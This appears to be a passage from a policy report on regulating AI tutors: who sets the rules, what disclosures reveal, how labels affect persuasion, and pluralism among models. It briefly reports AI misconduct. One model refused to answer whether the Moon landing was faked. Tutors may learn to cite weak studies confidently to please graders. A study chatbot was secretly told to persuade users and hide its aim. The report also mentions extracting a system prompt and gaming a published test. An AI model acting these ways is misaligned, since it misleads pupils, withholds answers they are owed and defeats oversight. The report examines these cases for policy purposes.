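The objection is strongest against a government that writes the test, applies it and chooses the penalty. Under the American memo, each agency does most of this for itself. The objection is a weaker argument against having any rule, since ministries already choose curricula and increasingly choose the tutor as well. Without a duty of balance, nothing stops a ministry from putting its own slant in the system prompt. A good rule would bind the government too, as the Education Act did in the *Dimmock* case over Al Gore's film, because Parliament had made balance a legal duty and a judge decided what it meant.

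Governments can also limit their rules to norms that can be checked against outcomes. A rule against unjustified confidence, tested on questions with known answers, would give officials little room to favour the ruling party, while a rule requiring "ideological neutrality" would give them far more. This approach protects pupils from overconfident tutors but doesn't help with open questions, where most of the political temptation arises.

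The usual proposal for these rules is an independent regulator, like Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting in Britain. Independence here means that ministers can't order the regulator to reach a particular decision, and that it must publish its reasons and can lose in court. GB News has both won and lost court cases against Ofcom. But ministers appoint Ofcom's chair, and regulators elsewhere have lost their independence without any change in their formal powers. In 2010 Hungary's parliament, which Viktor Orbán's party controlled, elected every member of a new media council to a nine-year term. A decade later the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government.

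Appointment rules can slow a government's efforts to gain control of a regulator. If a seven-member board replaces one member each year, a new government needs four years to appoint a majority, and by then it has usually faced an election. A regulator for AI tutors could also come to favor the developers, since it would depend on them for access to models and perhaps for expert staff. Having elected politicians decide questions of public values and outside scholars decide questions of fact would reduce both risks, and courts could hear appeals.

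The US Constitution already limits what a government can demand. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large social media companies moderate posts, partly to correct what their supporters saw as bias against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law that required every AI model to be politically neutral would probably meet the same objection if courts treat a model's answers as its developer's speech, which is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

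A government has more freedom when it is the customer. It can insist on a neutral model for its own offices, just as it can choose its own textbooks, but it generally can't use a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy against prostitution, because the government was trying to dictate their views outside the programme it was paying for. By the same reasoning, a federal agency could reject a slanted model, but it would have a weak legal case for refusing to deal with OpenAI because it disliked the answers ChatGPT gives the public.

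These limits protect developers better than they protect pupils. American courts give school boards wide discretion over what public schools teach, and a board largely exercises that discretion when it buys a tutor. Under *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), a public school can't force a pupil to salute the flag or profess a belief, so a tutor couldn't make her declare support for a policy before letting her continue. But free-speech law probably wouldn't stop a district from buying a tutor that gave her only one side's sources.

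## What disclosure can and cannot reveal

A district would find it harder to keep using an AI tutor if parents knew it was one-sided. Disclosure is also easier for officials to require than neutrality, because they only have to decide what a company must publish. Companies can disclose three things about a tutor, and each exposes a different kind of problem.

Disclosure of intent means publishing how the tutor is supposed to behave, usually in a behaviour specification. If a developer published a rule that its models should always rank a health agency above a local website, readers could argue against the rule and notice if a later version dropped it. They could also tell whether an odd answer was a mistake or intended.

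Disclosing a tutor's instructions means publishing its system prompts, the operator's settings and the contents of any library it searches. This would reveal whether a ministry had restricted the tutor to the ministry's own booklets, a restriction that no developer's specification would show.

Disclosure of behaviour means publishing audit results and transcripts. It can reveal a habit that nobody intended or wrote down, but it doesn't show where the habit came from, so a parent who wants it changed may not know whom to ask. For example, a tutor that always sides with the agency might be following the developer's rule or the operator's prompt, or it might have picked up the tendency in training.

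### What companies publish

OpenAI publishes the most about how it intends its models to behave. It has put the Model Spec in the public domain, keeps old versions online and has released prompts for testing models against it. It is less open about the instructions it gives its models. The study-mode prompt became public because Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print it. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises "further transparency" when system messages or local laws significantly change a model's behaviour. Such disclosure would matter a great deal to a pupil in a country with strict content rules, but OpenAI does not specify how soon it would tell her or how much.

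Anthropic publishes the principles it trains its models on and the system prompts for its consumer app. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in 2025, but a posted prompt isn't always the one in use. That July, for example, faulty code gave Grok old instructions. Google's model cards give a broad summary of how it trained and tested each model.

Education companies seem to publish little about how their tutors reason. EdReports found no textbook-style review of how well their AI features teach, and Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union doesn't require the company to publish its products' instructions. *Playing with the dials of belief*, an article about adjustable AI behaviour, notes that people outside the main providers can see little of how companies choose an assistant's settings or how often they change them.

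### Why models depart from the rules

A published rule describes what a developer wants, and the model may do something else. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec:

- Training can lag behind a change to the text.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug.
- No training process covers every situation that users create.
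- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently somewhere new.

A tutor can pick up a bad reasoning habit in training that would be hard to spot. Suppose graders reward answers that rest on good evidence, and most of those answers happen to cite a study. The model may learn just to cite a study, and when only a poor one exists, it may cite that one just as confidently. Its developer could publish an excellent rule about evidence and still release that tutor.

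OpenAI also says that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product, and doesn't fully describe how the company trains its models. OpenAI wants any departure from the objectivity default to be explicit, so that it stays "transparent and legible", but a pupil usually can't see an operator's instruction.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a test of how closely its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses, covering every section that applies to text. Researchers wrote the conversations with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each. Each conversation has a short rubric defining compliance in that case. To check the rubrics, people labelled invented replies as compliant or not, and the researchers looked for cases where the automatic verdict differed from the label.

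GPT-5 Thinking then graded each model's reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passed if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, passed 84% and 87%.

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, although part of it is probably because OpenAI rewrote the Spec after training the older models. The differences among the newest models mean less, because two percentage points is only about twelve conversations and the model with the highest score also did the grading. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are simple and the test doesn't weight them by importance or by how often they come up in real use.

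The test gives a parent little information about any single reasoning norm. It has fewer than three conversations per clause, so a model that failed two conversations about expressing uncertainty would lose only about a third of a point overall. A pass also doesn't show that a reply was balanced. In one conversation, the operator has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, the user asks for three, and the model passes by writing one. A tutor could likewise pass by following its operator's instruction to argue for one side, since the Spec lets operators give that instruction.

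### Slant that nobody wrote down

*Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review of the risks of chatbots, concludes that models' biases come largely from their training data and that human feedback is another important source. Either can bias a model without the developer writing a rule. Suppose 80 of every 100 passages about a disputed massacre in a model's training text give the government's death toll first. The model will tend to do the same. No employee decided that it should prefer official figures, so the developer has no decision to disclose.

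Feedback can strengthen such a tendency. If seven graders in ten prefer answers that open with the official figure, a model trained to please the typical grader may open with it almost every time. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that training can overlook minority preferences in this way. Even if the developer published its full grading guide, readers would not find this preference there, because the guide would not mention death tolls.

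Asking a tutor for its rules doesn't reliably reveal them. In Loi's early audit, Claude Sonnet 4 gave contradictory accounts of how it treats sources, and each account fitted the ratings it had just given. A parent who asked for its policy would have learned only how it behaved in that conversation.

Some behavioural tests miss this kind of slant too. Before their experiment on biased models, Fisher and colleagues gave each version a political questionnaire. The neutral version scored as centrist and declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, yet it still shifted opinions on some topics. Either slant or ordinary learning could explain the shift. An honest disclosure would have reported no slanted instructions and a centrist test result, so readers would not have expected any shift.

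### Do labels and warnings work?

Even a complete and accurate disclosure might not change what a learner believes. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The evidence suggests that telling them does very little to reduce the chatbot's influence.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and others saw no label. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. Other research is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes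 an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it.

A label that gives the chatbot's purpose does much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that secretly argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. The third also saw a card that stated the position the chatbot would argue for, showed part of its instructions and disclosed that it had been told to hide its aim.

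| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group knew this, including the group that saw no label. The fuller card made people argue back more and notice the attempt to persuade them. But about half of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained, even though these participants had read its instructions minutes earlier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the card's effect may fade as people get used to it. A pupil who saw it before every lesson might soon stop reading it.

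The card also depended on somebody knowing the aim. Most tutors have no instructions to persuade, and a slant from training data is unintended. In such cases, a supplier could only warn pupils that the tutor may favour one side.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested that sort of warning on 2,144 Americans. Each participant believed something that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.93 among people who had read that the model's training data was skewed against their party, and by 0.86 among those who had also read about its chief executive's political ties. The strongest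 warning cut the effect by 28%.

In this case the warning made people less receptive to the expert consensus. Republicans read that the training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and the effect didn't differ significantly between the two groups. People evidently discount a model they think is biased against their side, whether or not it is wrong on the question at hand. A vaguer warning, that AI can be biased and users should treat it as a helpful tool and not the final word, had no detectable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. Standard disclaimers on AI tutors probably have as little effect.

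Warnings can fail altogether when the model helps someone write. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, people moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers tried warning people before they wrote and telling them afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman told Scientific American. One plausible reason is that a half-finished sentence feels like the writer's own, so she is less likely to dispute it than a chatbot's argument.

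### Children, teachers and parents

Those experiments all tested adults, and children may find a warning harder to use. The best evidence comes from research on advertising. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* (van Reijmersdal and van Dam, 2020) tested notices on sponsored videos with 406 adolescents. For 15- and 16-year-olds, a notice that the video contained advertising was enough to make them think about persuasion. Those aged 12 to 14 also needed the notice to explain what advertising is for. Neither group became less inclined to buy the product.

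Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020), in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, studied 8- to 12-year-olds. A disclosure notice helped children recognise advertising if they could correctly recall the notice afterwards. Children who felt a strong bond with the presenter thought no worse of the brand, even when they understood that the video was meant to sell it. Similarly, a child who has used an AI tutor happily for three years might trust it no less, whatever notice appears on the screen.

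Trust in the tool also makes a warning less effective. One Chinese pupil interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) said that if the chatbot chose a different answer from one the pupil was unsure of, "I'll definitely believe it". Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

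*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) is more encouraging. Children were better at judging a chatbot when they could see its sources, test it themselves and draw on what they already knew about the subject. But pupils often turn to a tutor because they don't know the subject. The children also judged a chatbot by its stated purpose, so one designed to give wrong answers could count as trustworthy if it did so reliably. Children could therefore place some trust in a slanted tutor because of a stated purpose such as "helps you learn history".

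Teachers and parents are a better audience for detailed disclosure. They can read it before term, compare two products and try a few questions, without having to resist a persuasive answer during a lesson. None of these experiments tested whether they would do this, or whether schools would buy different tutors as a result.

### A one-page disclosure for a history tutor

Suppose a company called Fernhill sells a history tutor to English secondary schools. The company and its figures are invented, but its disclosure might look like this:

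| Entry | What Fernhill publishes | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The tutor runs on a named developer's model, in the version dated 3 September 2026. We will not change it before July 2027. | Partly. Repeated tests could suggest a switch, but only the developer could confirm the version. |
| Who wrote the instructions | Our staff wrote them with two history teachers. The full text and a list of library documents are on our website. No government or sponsor asked for changes. | Partly. An auditor with access to our systems could compare the text with what is running. Nobody could easily prove that no one asked. |
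| Open questions | We treat a factual question as settled when specialists broadly agree, and most moral questions as open. Whether the Holocaust happened is settled. Whether Britain should return the Parthenon Sculptures is open. | Yes, by asking the tutor these and similar questions in many wordings. |
| Expert consensus | The tutor explains what most historians think and why. It mentions serious dissent without giving it equal space. | Yes, if historians read a random sample of transcripts. |
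| Recent changes | On 12 October we told the tutor to suggest a second source for any official death toll. It now does so in 68% of test answers, up from 41%. | Yes, if we keep the old instructions available for testing. |
| Audit results | A university team ran 600 matched pairs of conversations. The tutor asked for more evidence for 44% of claims critical of Britain and 31% of claims favourable to it. We have not fixed this yet. | Yes, once the team publishes its questions and transcripts. |
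| Complaints | Write to the school or to us. We answer within ten school days. An outside reviewer hears appeals and publishes the decisions. | Mostly. Anyone can test the deadline and read the decisions, but not count complaints we never logged. |

The audit result is the most useful entry because it shows that the tutor demands more proof from Britain's critics than from its defenders. A parent who read only the instructions would find nothing wrong with them. If the claims in each pair were equally well supported, the tutor is teaching a slanted reasoning norm. The 13-point gap is far too wide to be chance, which would rarely produce more than about six points in a test of this size.

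Few twelve-year-olds would read the page. The advertising research suggests giving them one explicit sentence when it matters, such as "This tutor often asks for more proof when a source criticises Britain, so check the other side just as carefully." This tells pupils which fault to correct for, whereas a general warning of bias might only teach them to distrust the tutor. Researchers would still need to test whether it works.

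### Gaming the page

Publishing a score gives companies a reason to train for the test. A developer could teach its model to answer OpenAI's 596 conversations perfectly without improving anything else, so auditors would need new questions each year, as would any state that tests tutors.

A subtler way to game disclosure rules is to move the slant into something they don't cover. If Fernhill had to publish its prompt but not its library, it could write a fair prompt and fill the library with one-sided documents. This is a good reason to require all three kinds of disclosure, and to give behaviour the most weight, since a slant can affect people only through the tutor's answers.

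Pupils can also game a published prompt. Anyone who read OpenAI's study-mode instructions would learn that two wrong answers in a quiz get them the solution. Keeping the prompt secret offers little protection, as Willison showed.

Honest disclosure can also hurt the company that makes it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's aim thought worse of the campaign behind it and wanted tougher penalties for it. A company that volunteered an unflattering audit could lose sales to a competitor that had never commissioned one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit because companies can mislead. The disadvantage to honest companies is another reason to make disclosure compulsory.

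### Leaving it to the schools

The other serious objection is that disclosure gives schools a job they can't do. England has about 24,000 schools. If each spent two hours checking Fernhill's page, that would take 48,000 hours, about a year's work for thirty full-time staff, and most of it would repeat other schools' tests. Few schools would have anyone qualified to judge the results. A public body or university team could check the page once and give every school a short verdict, leaving teachers to decide whether the tutor suits their pupils.

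Disclosure can shift blame as well as work, since a supplier that disclosed the 13-point gap on its page might tell an angry parent that the school knew about it and bought the tutor anyway. American federal purchasing rules already allow some partisan judgements if the user can readily see them. That is more reasonable for an official who can choose another tool than for a pupil who has to use the one her school bought. School contracts should therefore state that disclosing a fault doesn't excuse the supplier from fixing it, and set a deadline for the fix.

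## Pluralism within one tutor and among many

A school that learns its AI tutor is slanted can wait for the supplier to fix it, but it would be in a better position if the tutor already showed pupils more than one way to weigh evidence, or if the school could switch to another tutor.

Pluralism within a tutor and pluralism among tutors protect against different problems. If half of a country's schools used a tutor that taught pupils to start from official sources, and half used one that taught them to start by asking who gains from a claim, both habits would be present in the country, but each pupil would learn only one. If every school used the same tutor and it taught both habits, each pupil would learn both, but a fault in that tutor would reach the whole country.

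### One question, three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for one model to be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model takes on a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a philosophy or a culture, and answers consistently with it.
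- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks an AI tutor whether her school should ban phones, and suppose three studies of such bans found slightly better marks and two found no change. Pluralism within one tutor and pluralism among many tutors could each vary the conclusion she hears or the reasoning norm behind it.

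| Form | Varying the conclusion | Varying the reasoning norm |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The tutor makes the case for a full ban, a ban in lessons and no ban | The tutor explains that some people want strong proof before restricting anyone, while others would try a ban now because the school can easily reverse it |
| Steerable | She asks for the answer of a head teacher who wants a ban | She asks the tutor to judge the studies as strictly as a medicines regulator would |
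| Distributional | Six conversations in ten favour a full ban, because six parents in ten do | Two conversations in ten start from teachers' experience, because two people in ten reason that way |

A tutor could easily do everything in the middle column without doing anything in the last. It might present three phone policies and tell her to judge each by its effect on marks. She would learn that people disagree about phones, but also that phone policies should be judged by their effect on marks, a norm that a parent worried about bullying would dispute.

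Steering can vary norms most directly, because a teacher can ask for a different one. Checking the result is harder, because a tutor told to reason like a strict regulator might just say "we need more research" about everything. A tester could ask it whether smoking causes cancer, since a strict reasoner who weighed the evidence would say yes. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that apply organisations' decision policies, shows why such checks matter. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended process.

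Distributional pluralism suits an individual pupil least. If one parent in ten opposes any ban, a pupil who asks about it has a 10% chance of hearing that view, and no way to tell that a classmate heard something else. In a class of thirty, about three pupils would hear it, so a teacher could have the class compare answers. But a tutor that matched how people reason would pass on their common mistakes as well as their good habits. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form mainly for simulating a population's views, and note that it would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

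They also found early evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match. Google's Gemma scored 0.36 against American respondents before post-training and 0.52 afterwards, and most of the other models they tested also matched people less closely afterwards. Developers can instead train for variety. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for teaching a single small model to give a range of views, whereas an earlier system combined several models that each represented one community.

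### Asking the public to write the rules

Each form requires someone to decide which perspectives count, and developers have experimented with asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that a model couldn't follow, which left 275 statements.

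Software then sorted the voters into two groups whose members had similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. For example, a statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

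*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answered this objection, because neither large group could outvote the other. It gave less protection to small minorities that didn't form a group of their own. If a religious community made up 3% of each group, all its members could have voted against a statement without coming close to blocking it.

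The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into 75 principles, which Anthropic (2023) published. They then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list emphasised objectivity and covering all sides more. The models did equally well on tests of language and maths. The model trained with the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and neither model was noticeably closer to one end of American politics than the other.

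When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, and the other model refused to answer. The public's rules seem to have changed the model's norm for when to give a verdict. But the researchers chose prompts they expected to bring out differences and had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

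They also kept most of the control. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, decided which submissions to delete and chose how to set the cut-off. The model had to work out the trade-off when two principles conflicted. Anthropic's current rules come mainly from its own staff. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) points out that no democratic process produces such documents and no independent body settles disputes about what they mean.

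OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty and on objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

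The criticism of pseudoscience is the most relevant to tutors, since it involves telling someone that a belief fails a standard of evidence. The survey is less informative about the Spec itself, because participants did not have to read it and OpenAI compared their preferences with one model's interpretation of it. The researchers didn't check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them, postponed others and rejected the rest, and the adopted changes edited the Spec without changing any model.

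*CoVal*, a newer project by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows what the public's own reasoning norms look like. It contains around 15,000 criteria that the same participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. Participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides when a prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. One wrote that the reply should "stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence", which sets a threshold for accepting a claim, much like the strict tutor's 90%.

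Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria and a shorter version, which keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the reply to include the Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked. The short version omits both requests but includes an instruction to mention gender equality. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

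In a test of the criteria on 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original study, a typical person preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time. One set of public criteria therefore predicts an individual's preference only modestly. A developer that wanted a pluralistic tutor would learn more from the full set, including the criteria that conflict, but the shorter set is much easier to train on.

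### National models and local versions

A country that distrusts foreign developers can build its own model. In 2025, a Swiss public-sector project released a model called Apertus, along with its training data, code, and weights (the internal numbers that make it work). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) explains that the Swiss wanted to keep control of AI, respect people's rights over their data, and let regions and institutions with fewer resources reuse the parts. A school system could run such a model itself and keep the same version for years, which would make it suitable for the kind of review textbooks get.

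*Apertus* (2025) describes the 11-article charter that guides the model on controversial topics, which draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. The developers wrote the charter and then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly approved of it. Respondents ranked the article on "Knowledge and Reasoning Standards" as the most important by a wide margin. That article calls for verified facts and sound reasoning, which almost anyone would support, so its popularity doesn't show whether the Swiss would prefer a tutor that defers to health agencies or one that asks who benefits.

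Apertus is also less independent than it looks. Swiss authors wrote the principles in its charter. To train Apertus on controversial topics, the developers used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well thousands of possible answers fitted those principles. The scores could have brought in reasoning norms that the charter doesn't mention.

Independent models can also be less accurate. In the developers' own tests, the larger Apertus model scored 69.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 87.5% for a Meta model of the same size. A ministry would have to decide how many extra mistakes it would accept in exchange for control.

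Most operators will find it cheaper to adapt an existing model to a curriculum, as Estonia did with ChatGPT Edu. An operator that checks only whether the tutor's answers are right could miss how it reaches them. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found that when models gave the same correct answer in two languages, they often showed different steps or ordered them differently. This happened in all 21 language pairs tested. Different steps don't necessarily reflect different norms, but a country that teaches in two languages should check whether its tutor teaches a different method in each.

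### Do competing models reason alike?

Switching tutors gives pupils a different reasoning norm only if the models differ. In their written guidance, OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on values than on how to treat evidence. McMullan and Frazier note that OpenAI lets its models tell some white lies while Anthropic almost entirely forbids them, but that both companies tell their models to prefer reliable sources.

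The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which compared models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. On a measure that compares meaning, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that two answers to the same prompt will look alike even when their ideas differ. They found that pairs expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of the original range.

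This criticism doesn't explain all of the similarity. The original study's pairs passed a stricter threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. Changing the prompt produced more variety, so a teacher could get more varied replies without changing models.

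Forecasts reveal more about how models weigh evidence than metaphors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Spiro concludes that the three act almost like a single forecaster.

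That conclusion is too strong, because some correlation is built into the measure. Suppose two models each picked a probability at random between 25% and 75%, and half of the events happened. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.92 even though the models shared no reasoning, because each outcome pushes both errors in the same direction. A better sign of a shared habit is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected and which models and questions one compares.

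The most direct evidence on norms comes from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), which tested six models from five families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. In one experiment, the models read about two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new river forecasts.

The villagers then explained other events, such as a summer fever that one account blamed on goat pens and another on spirits. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster extra credit for natural explanations and almost none for spiritual ones, so they shared a norm about how far a good track record should count. When Guan told the models that people in the village believed in spirits, four of those five still made this distinction and one stopped.

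In another experiment, models and people rated the credibility of vague New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Guan tested each model both as itself and in the role of a human participant, which made twelve comparisons. The models rated the spiritual leader as more credible in ten of these and rated the two about equally in the other two. The experiment used only two statements, so the result may not hold for other wording. But it shows that several competing models share a norm about sources that most people don't follow.

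Models don't agree on everything. In Loi's study of named sources, some models changed their ratings noticeably and others barely did. A school that wants a second tutor for variety should compare how the two handle evidence before it buys, because a tutor from a different company may not teach a different norm.

### The case against pluralism

**Pluralism could teach pupils that settled facts are matters of taste.** Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second condition has the same weakness as the behavioural criterion, since it would let in creationism in the United States. They recognise the danger of false balance and suggest that models could indicate how much support each answer has, but add that models do this poorly.

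A simpler remedy is to drop the popularity condition for questions of fact. Pluralism about norms needs a limit too. "Start from official sources" and "ask who gains" are both defensible, but "believe whoever shares your politics" isn't, and a teacher can show this by checking how often it leads to false beliefs.

**Families would probably choose tutors that confirm what they already believe**, since people discount a model they think is biased against their side. Parents like those in *Mozert* and *Mahmoud* might well prefer a tutor of their own to an opt-out. This could do serious harm, because people who have learned different norms, like Ruth and Omar, can't always settle a dispute by looking at more evidence.

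This is a good argument for having schools choose the tutors, at least for lessons. A school could give a class two tutors and have pupils ask both the same question. The pupils would see the disagreement together, with a teacher there to explain it. Families would still choose what their children use at home, as they choose newspapers and churches.

**Young children can't choose well between reasoning norms.** An eight-year-old doesn't know that there are different standards of proof, so she can't ask for another. Even a fourteen-year-old may pick whichever tutor agrees with her. Teachers can choose for them at first, teach one norm with its reasons, and introduce a rival once pupils can apply the first. This shouldn't count as indoctrination by Siegel's test, because pupils would eventually be able to question the first norm.

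A tutor might offer to reason like a scientist, a lawyer or a journalist, but its developer still chooses those options and decides how each one reasons. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives, but OpenAI would presumably define them.

Outsiders could write some of the options instead. Historians could describe how they weigh a witness's account, and a religious community could describe how it reasons about its own texts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends stating whose judgements define success, for example a whole country's or one group's. The historians could then check whether the tutor reasons as they do. With an open-weight model, an operator could add the historians' version without the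 developer's permission, though the model would keep habits from its training.

### A shared core with variation above it

The best answer to most of these objections is to require every tutor to follow a small core of norms that outsiders can test, and to let tutors differ on the rest. The core could include four rules:

- Quote sources and report figures accurately.
- Match confidence to how often answers turn out to be right.
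- Show the evidence for a conclusion and say what would count against it.
- Apply the same standard of proof whichever side benefits.

These rules cover much of what Marchal and colleagues mean by competence and falsifiability. Beyond this core, tutors could differ on how much proof to require before acting, how far to defer to officials, and whether to look first at a claim's source or at who gains from it. Each tutor would tell pupils which approach it was using. Loi's "Liberal" constitution has a similar structure.

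Two such tutors would give the girl who asked about phones the same account of the five studies. One might then advise the school to wait for better evidence, while the other might suggest trying a ban for a term because the school could easily reverse it. If she used both, she could see that they agreed about the research but disagreed about how much evidence a reversible rule needs.

Officials would be tempted to keep adding to the core until it left little room for variation. It would help to admit a norm only if people on both sides of a dispute could agree on how to test it. "Trust health agencies" would not qualify, because some agencies deserve more trust than others. "Give an agency as much weight as its record supports" would qualify wherever the agency has a record that both sides accept, and tutors could reasonably differ where it doesn't.
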